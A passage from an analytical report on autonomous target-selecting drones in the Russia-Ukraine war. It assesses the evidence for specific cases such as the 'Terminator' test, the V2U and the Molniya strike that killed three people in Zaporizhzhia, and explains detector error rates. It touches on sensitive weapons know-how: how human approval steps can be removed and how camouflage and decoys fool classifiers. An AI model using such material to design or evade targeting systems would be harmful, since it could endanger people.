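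A drone may instead propose a target for a human to confirm. With the Hornet, a US-made drone that Ukraine has used since the spring of 2026, the software may reportedly flag an object, which an operator then selects before the drone dives. The operator still chooses a particular object, but the software has influenced what the operator looks at. The link between operator and drone must also work at the moment of confirmation. RFE/RL notes that one person could supervise several Hornets at once, which would require fewer operators but leave each of them less time to look at each target.

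In the third arrangement, no operator confirms the target. A self-targeting drone attacks any object it finds in a set area that belongs to a class it was trained to identify. The last human decision is the choice of class and area, which may come before launch. In the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike, investigators thought the software had most likely selected some propane tanks, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

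A drone that waits for an operator to confirm its target may need no new hardware to select targets itself. It can already find objects, label them and dive on them, so a developer only has to remove the step in which it waits for approval. The maker of the kit that recognises minivans sells it as an aid that detects targets and locks on to them, but CSIS reports that the crew can also upload a mission to find and destroy targets in a specified zone without any communication. Similarly, the German company Helsing describes its HX-2 attack drone as able to detect, identify and attack targets autonomously, but insists that a human always makes the key decisions.

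Policy is then the main thing that stops a crew from using the more autonomous setting. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist, wrote in September 2026 that Ukrainian defence ministry guidelines require a human to verify the target before the final attack. According to her, Russia considers a weapon to be under human control if someone can set its parameters or deactivate it. The same drone could therefore need approval for each strike in Ukraine's army but not in Russia's. There are also practical reasons to keep a person involved. Valle (2026) suggests in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

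A drone can follow a target the pilot has marked on the screen without recognising what it is. To choose a target itself, it needs a detector trained to recognise objects such as trucks, and enough computing power to run it. CSIS found that a leading Ukrainian maker of terminal guidance was still testing automatic targeting as a separate product. Adding automatic targeting is nevertheless mainly a programming task, and the *New York Times* points out that talented coders anywhere could copy and modify the cheaper systems.

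### Why the search area matters

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a drone is allowed to attack any military truck in an area that holds 10 military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles. Its detector flags 90% of the military trucks and 5% of the civilian vehicles. On average, it flags 9 military trucks and 10 civilian vehicles. If the drone dives on one of the flagged vehicles at random, it is more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military truck.

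Now put the same detector over an area with 10 military trucks and 10 civilian vehicles. It still marks 9 of the trucks, but it wrongly marks only 0.5 civilian vehicles on average, or one every second flight. The civilian share of the marked vehicles falls from 53% to about 5%, although nobody has touched the software. In general, with M military trucks and C civilian vehicles present, that share is

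0.05C / (0.9M + 0.05C)

so it depends on the ratio of civilian to military vehicles as much as on the quality of the detector.

Limiting the search area reduces the number of civilian vehicles the drone marks as targets, but not always their share of the vehicles marked. Cutting a uniform stretch of road in half leaves 5 trucks and 100 civilian vehicles. The expected number of civilian vehicles marked drops from 10 to 5, but they still make up 53% of the total marked. To lower that share, the commander has to draw the boundary around a place where military vehicles gather and civilian ones don't, such as a depot. A time limit can have the same effect if a curfew keeps civilian vehicles off the road. Both limits can fail if the commander's information is out of date. If the 10 trucks leave before the drone arrives, it will still mark about 10 of the 200 civilian vehicles, and every vehicle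 it marks will be civilian.

Developers could instead improve the software, but to get down to an average of 0.5 wrongly marked vehicles among 200, they would have to cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. Raising the threshold for marking a vehicle would also reduce these errors, but the drone would miss more military trucks. If it then marked 60% of military trucks and 1% of civilian vehicles, it would mark 6 of the 10 trucks and 2 of the 200 civilian vehicles, so a quarter of its possible targets would still be civilian.

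RFE/RL reported that Ukrainian drones were destroying trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that military and civilian vehicles share. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said that a human always authorises the strike. If so, an operator could reject the ten civilian vehicles in the example, provided the picture is good enough and there is time to look.

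### How recognition fails

The detector's error rates, which the example treats as fixed, change in the field with the weather, the background and any changes the enemy has made to its vehicles. According to CSIS, fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary optical and infrared sensors, and dense towns confuse both algorithms and trained operators. CSIS gives no error rate for any of these conditions. Smoke should hinder a camera much as fog does.

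Software can also fail to recognize a target that looks unfamiliar. In June 2026 pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted in zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the pictures in the training set. A person still recognizes the truck at once, but developers need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain the software. The Russians can change the pattern by the time the retraining is done, and a truck with black-and-white swirls had already appeared.

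Developers could make the detector more tolerant, so that it accepts a truck of any colour, but it would then accept other things too. De Cubber gives the example of a detector trained on military buses, which nobody would want to generalise to school buses. If Ukrainian developers respond to the paint protecting Russian convoys by making their detectors more tolerant, their drones could mistakenly attack more civilians.

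Humphreys and De Cubber were predicting what the stripes would do, and Brave1 declined to discuss specifics. The evidence on decoys is just as limited. In November, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) described pickup trucks with uniformed dummies and mock machine guns beside supply roads, and noted that there was no reliable data on whether they worked. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should design decoys to fool automated classifiers as well as commanders. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes decoys, has reason to claim success, but he concedes that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

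CSIS calls decoys and camouflage one of the most pressing challenges for automatic recognition, but it also reports in its key findings that AI software counters tricks that deceive the human eye. Both can be true at different times, since a new decoy may work until developers retrain the detector on it.

Soldiers who use the weapons describe them more cautiously than the people who sell them. A captain responsible for new technology in Ukraine's Khartia brigade and other technicians told the *New York Times* that AI-enhanced weapons are often "brittle", can do only a few things and hit less accurately than weapons steered by a skilled pilot. The newspaper's reporter watched a test in which a drone repeatedly chased down a moving car after the pilot had locked on to it, whatever the driver did. But he noted that it was daylight, the car was slow and alone, and there were no branches or power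 lines in the way.

### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

Published hit rates measure whether a drone reached its target, not whether the target was the right one, so a drone that hits a civilian bus could count as a success.

In the most widely quoted comparison, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance, and it cites no independent trial for the comparison. Its interviews with front-line operators also suggest that the baseline is low because many pilots are inexperienced. Most missions with small, cheap drones have a success rate of 10 to 15%, but highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50%, so the improvement over their results would be much smaller.

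The 70–80% hit rate is still hard to reconcile with the Khartia captain's view that skilled humans are more accurate, but the two may refer to different conditions. A good pilot can pick the weak spot on a tank when the picture is clear, but will probably miss altogether if the screen goes blank. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per launch or per lock-on, because drones that crash on the way lower only the per-launch rate. Comparing a per-lock-on rate for guided drones with a per-launch rate for human pilots would make the guidance look better than it is.

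Another high figure, a direct-hit rate of over 70% for the type of drone Lipa flew, comes from the manufacturer's sales pamphlet (DroneXL, 2026) and has not been independently checked.

The HX-2 has the best-documented gap between trials and combat. Helsing says it hit close to 100% of its targets in tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. In Ukraine it reached the target in 5 of 14 missions, or 36%, according to internal German defence ministry data cited in Világgazdaság's *Az ukrán fronton tesztelik a fegyvert, amire a németek várnak* (2026). GeekWeek's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani?* (2026) traces the same count to a document that the Ukrainian armed forces gave the ministry. Helsing objected that the sample was too small for reliable statistics. With so few missions, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 15% to 60%, but even 60% is far below the trial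 results.

The 36% figure doesn't measure target recognition alone, because the listed faults include unstable video and awkward touchscreen controls as well as limited automatic target detection. Bloomberg separately reported that only a quarter of the drones launched successfully. According to Kyiv Post, Bloomberg's story relied on an internal presentation and five people familiar with the drone's performance. Helsing rejected many of the findings, including the high rate of failed take-offs. Most of the failed missions in the ministry's data had technical causes rather than Russian jamming, so better resistance to jamming would not have prevented those failures.

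Later trials went better. In a secret German comparison in October 2025, the HX-2 reportedly scored 17 hits in 17 launches, while rival company Stark's Virtus drone missed twice. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, notes that the result came from leaks and that the German general Carsten Breuer later spoke publicly of a hit rate above 90%. At a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, 17 HX-2s reportedly made 15 successful attacks and two near misses. UNITED24 Media took this result from Axios, and Helsing confirmed it.

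These trials are better evidence than a sales brochure because prospective customers ran them. But neither army has released a full report that outsiders could check, and a training area has fewer of the conditions that cause problems at the front. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reported in November that both German drones had passed another round of tests. The procurement agency released photographs of each drone just before it struck a tank, but according to UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* (2026), the agency did not disclose how many drones it had launched or how many had hit.

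## Has Ukraine used drones that choose their own targets?

Ukraine has probably used drones that choose their own targets, in small numbers and mostly as tests. Almost all the evidence is statements by people who make or promote these weapons. The statements are worth taking seriously, but they don't establish what the drones hit or whether they killed anyone.

### Saker Scout

The first claims that Ukraine had used such drones came in 2023 and concerned the Saker Scout, a quadcopter that can carry 3 kg of explosives for about 12 km. According to Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, the Scout can identify up to 64 types of Russian military object and keeps working where the enemy is jamming radio signals.

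In early September 2023 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it had put the Scout drone into service. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ministry of Defense demonstrated Ukrainian drone with artificial intelligence* (2023), the ministry said the Scout recognises enemy vehicles by itself and records their coordinates. This is a reconnaissance role, in which someone else decides whether to attack.

In mid-October, New Scientist reported that Ukraine was also using the Scout in an autonomous attack mode and called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot", according to The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone*. A few days later, Forbes published a story by David Hambling, one of the two writers who had drawn attention to the Kargu-2 in Libya. Saker's developers told him that their drones were striking Russian forces autonomously.

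Reports that the attacks were "confirmed" rely on statements from Saker, the company that built the drone. DailyAI's *Drones are killing Russian soldiers autonomously in Ukraine* (2023) acknowledged that official data was lacking, although its headline presented the killings as fact. The following year, Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* still described the autonomous attacks as something Saker had "claimed". Saker's staff were well placed to know how units used their drone, but they also had a product to promote. They talked of attacks at "machine-speed" that could be "transformational in defeating Russian forces".

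Even if the developers were right, such attacks seem to have been rare. DroneXL (2023), summarising the Forbes story, reported that units had used the autonomous mode only minimally, which leaves the number of attacks unclear. The Scout can also look for targets for teams with piloted attack drones, who check each target before they strike. In those attacks, a human chooses the target even though software spots it first. These two uses may explain why the ministry described a reconnaissance drone while the company described an attack drone.

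The Decoder also reported that the Scout attacks only objects such as tanks, not people. Such attacks could still kill people, since a tank usually has a crew. New Scientist thought it almost certain that the strikes were killing soldiers. That is a reasonable guess if the drones were hitting occupied vehicles, but there were no confirmed casualties.

### The "Terminator" test

New Scientist published a much more specific account on 10 June 2026. Its headline is also the title of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The phrase "for the first time" suggests that the magazine no longer regarded the deaths it had inferred in 2023 as established.

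The account came from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs and co-owns the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center and spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. He described a test with ten quadcopters that took place about two years earlier. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the crew programmed them to fly 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. The drones were to attack whatever they found in a set area.

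"There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The crew couldn't see any video either. Human-piloted drones later flew over the area to see what had happened. They found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

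If this is accurate, the attacks were fully autonomous. People chose the area and launched the drones, but nobody picked out the truck or the soldiers or could have stopped an attack. The last human decision came about ten minutes before the search began. Kokhanovskyy's account is clearer than the UN panel's passage on Libya because he described a deliberate test and said outright that the drones had no link.

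It is less clear how he knew. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) states that the test did not involve Aero Center, while AVBrief describes the drones as Kokhanovskyy's own. The first account is more likely, because a writer is unlikely to add such a specific exclusion by accident. If so, Kokhanovskyy had less commercial reason to exaggerate, since he wasn't advertising his company's product, but he may have been repeating what others had told him.

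The evidence for the deaths is weaker than the evidence that the test took place. No video showed what the drones attacked, so the people who ran the test inferred the deaths from what the piloted drones saw later. Artillery, mines and piloted drones also killed soldiers on that part of the front. A picture of the same spot taken shortly before the test would help rule out these other causes.

If each drone destroyed one target, the two soldiers and the truck would account for three of the ten drones. The other seven may have crashed, found nothing, or hit something that the piloted drones didn't detect. A single drone may also have hit the truck and killed soldiers standing beside it. In that case, the software would have targeted the truck rather than the soldiers.

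Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones saw would be killed, but this can't be literally true if they used an ordinary object detector, which reports only objects that fall into fixed classes and score above a confidence threshold. Without knowing those settings, we can't tell whether the drones were set to detect people, or how they would have responded to a civilian car.

The date is also uncertain. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar "about two years ago", during the Ukrainian counteroffensive. These details conflict. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut began in June 2023 and had stalled by that winter. By mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar and Ukrainian troops were defending it. If the test was part of the counteroffensive, it happened nearly three years before the interview,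 around the time of the Saker Scout reports. If it happened in 2024, "counteroffensive" must refer to a smaller local attack, or Kokhanovskyy or a reporter made a mistake.

The test could have happened even if someone misremembered its date by a year. The earlier date is technically plausible, since Ukraine already had a quadcopter with onboard target recognition in September 2023. But without a reliable date, the account is much harder to match with other records, such as footage from the piloted drones or Russian reports of losses.

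Some retellings made the story sound more certain than it was. Two days after the story appeared, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) stated that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, and changed "a couple" of soldiers to two. In August, the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) was more careful, saying that "if confirmed", this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That was still an overstatement, because newspapers had reported such a use in Libya five years earlier, although they couldn't establish that it had happened.

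The test probably took place roughly as Kokhanovskyy described. He works in the industry, he gave his name, and he described nothing that required unusual technology. The deaths are plausible but unproven. According to AVBrief, his company has not repeated the trial, but others may have.

### Strikes on Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for six months in 2026, is the most senior person to have said that Ukraine has used drones that choose their own targets. He said that in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection to a pilot, but that nobody was mass-producing it yet. He made the claim in an interview on 30 July, after President Volodymyr Zelensky had dismissed him. The New York Times published the interview the next day in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*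 (Kramer, 2026), which reports the claim in a single sentence.

The article doesn't name the drone or its manufacturer, or give a date or place for any strike. Fedorov showed Kramer a phone video of an armed robotic unicycle, but the article mentions no footage of the drone. He brought up the drone while listing technologies he would like to work on if he moved to a private company, so he may have had a personal interest in making it sound promising.

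The newspaper gave a little more detail on 24 August, in its article about the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to the Romanian version, Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, Fedorov said that the tests took place "in recent months", that the drones targeted fuel depots and military equipment, and that no civilians were killed. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), however, no deaths from the attacks had been reported. Fedorov's version does not rule out that soldiers died. It is also unclear how he knew that no civilians were killed, because a drone without a radio link cannot send back pictures of what it hit. Ukraine could have checked with satellites or other drones, but neither article mentions this.

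Strikes on moving military equipment would be better evidence that the software chose the target than strikes on fuel depots. A depot doesn't move, so planners can pick a particular tank from a satellite picture and send an ordinary drone to its coordinates. The drone chooses the target only if the planners name the depot and leave the choice of tank to the software. A New York Times feature copied as *Ukranian Drones* describes a drone that hit an oil-storage tank "without a pilot at the controls", but that phrase doesn't tell us whether a person had picked the tank before launch.

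Fedorov's earlier statements don't settle the matter:

- While he was still minister for digital transformation, he announced that a carrier drone could take two small attack drones up to 300 km, after which they "autonomously find and attack targets". Babel's *Ukrainian defense forces use AI-based parent drone in combat* gives aircraft, air-defence systems and infrastructure as possible targets and puts the cost at $10,000 per mission. "Find" could mean choosing one of several aircraft, or just locating the one that planners had chosen.
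- In June 2026 he called cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them "the next step", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. If the carrier's drones had already been choosing targets in combat, this would be an odd way to put it.
- On 1 July, when reporters asked why Ukraine was now striking Crimea, he credited a new technological stage of the war. As quoted by the news agency Interfax-Ukraine (2026), he didn't say that the drones chose their targets. Better navigation or longer range would fit his answer equally well.

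Another official offers some support. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the defence minister, said that systems that select their own targets were in the first stages of combat testing in both Ukraine and Russia, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He knows the technology well, but he is not a fully independent source because he advises the ministry that Fedorov ran.

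These statements make it likely that the Crimean tests took place. As defence minister, Fedorov would know about them, and his claim was modest, since he said the drone was still being tested. The attacks would have gone against the ministry guidelines that require a human to verify the target, unless tests were exempt. But Fedorov was Ukraine's most prominent advocate of robotic warfare, and only Russia can examine any wreckage left in Crimea.

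### Terminal guidance and the Hornet

Most of the drones in Ukraine that newspapers call AI drones do not choose their own targets. Meduza explains that both armies had used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The best-known example is the Bumblebee, whose pilot marks the target before the software takes over.

Companies such as Ukraine's NORDA Dynamics sell this kind of guidance as a module that a unit can add to an ordinary drone. The figure of more than 50,000 modules from one Ukrainian company is for deliveries, so it doesn't show how many flew or how many strikes they completed.

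Press summaries often do not clearly distinguish between choosing a target and reaching it. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) describes drones capable of "independently targeting and attacking a target" without human intervention at the final stage. A reader could easily take this to mean that the drone decides what to attack. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) reports more exactly that drones sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own.

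In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study and used to advise the Ukrainian government, said in an interview that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). She said this after the Saker Scout reports and after the "Terminator" test, whichever of the test's two dates is correct. She may not have known about the test. Even if she did, most people would not call a single trial with ten drones deployment, so her judgement and Kokhanovskyy's account can both be right.

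Officials have described Ukraine's aims differently. In April 2026 an official named Tsvok told AP (2026) that Ukraine's goal for battlefield AI was efficiency and not "100% autonomy", and that it wanted a system that would speed up decisions and work more closely with its Western partners. Fedorov had told the New York Times that Ukraine was trying to encourage "every stage of autonomy". Tsvok had a reason to reassure Western governments, some of which would object to weapons that attack without human approval, while Fedorov wanted developers to move faster.

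The Hornet matters more than any of the tests because Ukraine uses so many Hornets. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 against targets inside Russia in the three months to September 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is about 110 a day, although the figure comes from one unnamed source and doesn't show how many reached a target. Each Hornet costs about $6,000 and carries 4.5 kg of explosives, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

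Janes says the Hornet's optical system is built to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reports the defence ministry's description of AI that identifies targets in the final phase of flight. Brave1 says a human approves every strike, but neither description makes clear whether the drone waits for that approval. If one Hornet in a hundred attacked without approval, there would be about 100 such attacks in three months, ten times the number of drones in the "Terminator" test.

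A video that the Azov Brigade released in April 2026 shows a red square marking a Russian truck as a potential target before a Hornet hits it. If the footage came from the drone's own camera, as the square suggests, someone was probably receiving it live, because the impact would have destroyed any recording on board. An operator could then have watched the approach, which wasn't possible in the "Terminator" test. But the video doesn't show whether an operator chose the truck, approved the software's choice or only watched. The Hornet can strike at 200 km/h, so an operator who first sees the red square from a kilometre away has 18 seconds to check what is inside it before impact.

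## Has Russia used drones that choose their own targets?

There is fairly strong evidence that Russian drones have attacked with nobody steering them, and software probably picked the target in at least some of those attacks. The main sources on Russia's drones are Ukrainians who have taken the wreckage apart. The conclusion that software picked targets depends on code that Ukrainian investigators say they have read but that outsiders have had no chance to check.

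Much of the evidence also comes from one man, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert known by the call sign Flash, who inspects captured drones and posts his findings on social media. News sites in several countries repeat them, so five articles about the same drone may depend on a single inspection. Beskrestnov also advises the Ukrainian government, though his claims have sometimes been more cautious than the headlines about him.

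### KUB and Lancet

The first claims that Russia had used such drones date from spring 2022 and concern the KUB, a small Russian loitering munition. Its manufacturer, ZALA, had advertised software that could recognise types of object, and wreckage was found in Ukraine within weeks of the full-scale invasion. Fortune (2022) reported that human rights campaigners and technologists feared such munitions would lead to weapons that kill without a human decision. But a crew can also send a KUB to fixed coordinates, and the wreckage didn't show that any KUB had chosen its own target.

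The Lancet, a loitering munition that Russia has used far more often, carries a camera that lets an operator pick the target. Later versions could lock on by themselves near the end of the flight, although the Institute for the Study of War noted in June 2025 that this function had reportedly been glitchy on the Lancet-3. Even a reliable lock-on would normally have been only terminal guidance, which steers the munition to a target the operator has already picked. Beskrestnov said in July 2026 that Lancets had long carried "some systems and AI elements", but this is too vague to show that any Lancet chose its own target.

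### The V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published a detailed description of a more autonomous weapon, the V2U, on 9 June 2025. It is a propeller-driven loitering munition that takes off from a catapult and carries a 2.9 kg warhead. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), HUR first noticed it at a military display in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025.

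By mid-May Beskrestnov was reporting 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front (Calibre Defence, *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*). Ukrainian troops also shot one down near Pokrovsk, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region*. In August a reconnaissance version, which lands by parachute, appeared along the whole front (Fakty, *Розвідник з ШІ*, 2025). Beskrestnov said at the time that he did not know who made the drones.

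The wreckage contained a camera, a 128-gigabyte drive, a laser rangefinder that points at the ground and a Chinese minicomputer. The minicomputer is built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module that can run image-recognition software without connecting to a server. HUR thinks the V2U navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, as some of Ukraine's long-range drones do. The rangefinder may provide a second way to navigate. Analysts at RUSI, a London think tank, say in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* (2025) that a drone flying low and level can measure how the ground rises and falls and match the result to a map. This could help where shelling has changed the ground's appearance too much for the pictures to match.

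A drone could use all of this equipment just to navigate, but HUR said the V2U's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Euromaidan Press expected it to look for tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences that match images in its memory. In the Calibre Defence analysis, Sam Cranny-Evans thought such vehicles would be easy to recognise because little else looks like them. But he pointed out that both armies do much of their driving near the front in civilian vehicles, and that nobody outside the programme knew what the Russians had trained the V2U to attack.

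At first, a person could also take control of the V2U. The drones that HUR described in June 2025 carried a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which let an operator watch the video and steer. In September, Beskrestnov reported that he had now examined three without a modem, and concluded that the V2U no longer had "a single communication channel" (Mezha's *New version of V2U, now fully AI-powered*). But in February 2026 he photographed a V2U with a Chinese mesh modem, a radio that can pass data from one drone to the next (Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*). Evidence from one V2U therefore doesn't establish how another attacked. When a V2U hit an industrial district of Kharkiv on 1 January 2026, Telegraf reported in *Загроза майбутнього* (2026) that the type chooses its own targets, but gave no details of that drone's equipment.

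In May 2025 Beskrestnov wrote that seven V2Us had formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, using colours painted on their wings to recognise one another. He said they had then dived at cars near a parcel depot and at people in a market. If the drones did choose these targets, Long War Journal suggests, the software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because Ukrainian soldiers drive them.

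A third explanation is that a person chose the market as the target. The attack took place about four months before Beskrestnov reported V2Us without modems, when the type could still be flown by hand over the phone network. He described what the drones had "noticed", which nobody can see from the ground. Neither Long War Journal nor Calibre Defence mentions any deaths.

### Modified Shahed and Geran drones

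The Shahed-136, which Russia calls the Geran, is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. The ordinary version flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. In 2025 Ukrainian air defence units intercepted an upgraded version, the MS001, in the Sumy region. A Ukrainian major general said it contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin module capable of 67 trillion operations a second, according to IBTimes Australia. The general also said the module powered object recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The upgraded Shahed described in Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești* also had a video camera and optical guidance.

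Recognising an object is only part of choosing a target. After videos of Shahed attacks set off speculation, Beskrestnov distinguished between recognising a target, selecting it automatically and steering to it, Pryamyi reports. He said cameras with neural networks could already recognise objects and keep them in view, but ranking targets and deciding to attack would come in the "immediate future". He also reported a modified drone, the Geran Seeker, that could recognise a target and guide itself to it, but these abilities do not show whether a person or the drone chose the target.

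In July 2026 he told Radio NV that full automation of the Shaheds was "only a matter of time", according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). So he didn't think Russia had achieved it yet, a year after the first reports of the MS001. Some Shaheds have also carried mesh modems, which may let an operator intervene. There is good evidence that the MS001 and similar drones can process images, but no evidence that any of them has chosen a target in an attack.

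### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheaper and simpler fixed-wing drone that Russian units build from plywood and basic parts close to the front. It normally needs an operator and a radio link. In October 2025 Beskrestnov reported that some Molniyas could lock on to a target chosen by a person and fly the rest of the way on their own. They need this mainly because the radio signal disappears near the ground (UNITED24 Media).

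At the start of July 2026 he said that a Molniya with no control antenna had attacked an important Ukrainian site. According to RBC-Ukraine, it carried only a camera and a computer, a combination he had previously seen only in the V2U. On 3 July he wrote that the Russians had begun using this version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). The city lies less than 20 km from the front.

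Three days later, on 6 July, about six Molniyas approached the city together. Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio signals from any of them. One flew towards a petrol station but hit the wall of an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Oleksii Svirin (41), Roman Karpii (48) and Tetiana Bubynets (19), an accounting student who had tried to run as the drone came towards her.

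The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. Its sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. They believed that Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and left its software to pick out an object there, most likely the propane tanks. Meduza sets out their evidence:

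- The recovered drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- They contained Jetson Orin minicomputers.
- The investigators could read a module's memory because nobody had encrypted it. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to keep to its route.
- The same memory held code which, they said, showed the kinds of object that the drone's software could recognise and attack. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that these included propane tanks.

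Ukrainian officials also said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. Beskrestnov's posts imply a slightly later start, since he treated the Molniya without an antenna as a new discovery around 1 July. The officials may have worked out the date from older wreckage, or the first tests may have used V2Us, which Rzeczpospolita reported Russia was also testing there. The size of the programme is also uncertain. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported on 9 July that Russia was launching up to ten Molniyas of all kinds a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction. If so, the autonomous drones described as used "en masse" there amounted to only a handful a day.

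### Did the software choose the target?

Sources outside Ukraine have confirmed only a small part of this evidence. The newspaper's reporters saw two Molniyas that had failed to explode and photographed the module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. Neither the newspaper nor Nvidia is reported to have checked the code.

According to Meduza, the lethal drone's wreckage doesn't appear in the article, and accounts of the article differ on which drone the readable code came from. Meduza says it came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tom's Hardware mentions modules from both this attack and intact test drones. If the investigators read the code from another drone of the same type, they still learned what that type can do, but the crew may have loaded different settings for the 6 July attack.

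The missing antenna and the radio silence make it very unlikely that an operator was steering by radio. An operator steering through a fibre-optic cable would also produce no radio signal, and the Institute for the Study of War had already reported that Russian developers were fitting such cables to cheaper drones. Beskrestnov said in July 2026 that Russia was testing a fibre-optic Molniya. But investigators would be very unlikely to miss the large spool that such a drone carries, and they described finding a camera and a computer.

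Rzeczpospolita also raises the possibility that the drone was flying to a fixed point, which is harder to rule out. Planners could have marked one of the station's tanks before launch, as with the fuel depots in Crimea. The stored terrain images fit this explanation as well as they fit the investigators' account.

The code is therefore the decisive evidence. Beskrestnov says that these drones usually run YOLOv5, an open-source program that finds objects in images. The standard version recognises cars, trucks, trains and people, among other things, but not propane tanks. If the module contained a version that could recognise them, someone had trained it to do so, which would be strange for a drone that only flew to coordinates. Ukraine could largely settle the matter by letting outside experts examine a copy of the memory.

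The point of impact doesn't show whether the software had found the tanks, had selected something else or was still following its route, because the drone hit a wall before it reached anything it might have chosen. The collision may have had nothing to do with target recognition. Beskrestnov later said that autonomous drones can fly only 20 to 40 metres above the ground to avoid radar, and a nine-storey apartment block is almost 30 metres tall.

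There is no real doubt that the drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people. The investigators are probably right that it was built to choose an object at the station and that no human could intervene, but it is unknown whether it had chosen one before it crashed. In the Ukrainian "Terminator" test, by contrast, someone described the autonomous mode clearly, but nobody saw what killed the soldiers.

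Even by the investigators' account, the software was searching for a tank, not targeting the three people who died. They were standing near the wall that the drone hit.

Russian sources add little. On 1 July, Life.ru, a news site that receives money from Russia's digital ministry, presented the Molniya without an antenna as an example of the Russian arms industry's progress (*Без связи и контроля извне*, 2026). The article took its facts from Beskrestnov's post, so it doesn't confirm them independently, though the site evidently saw no reason to deny them. The article also appeared five days before the deaths. The accounts of the newspaper's investigation in Meduza, Tom's Hardware, Rzeczpospolita and The Insider quote no Russian official on the strike.

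### Full or partial autonomy

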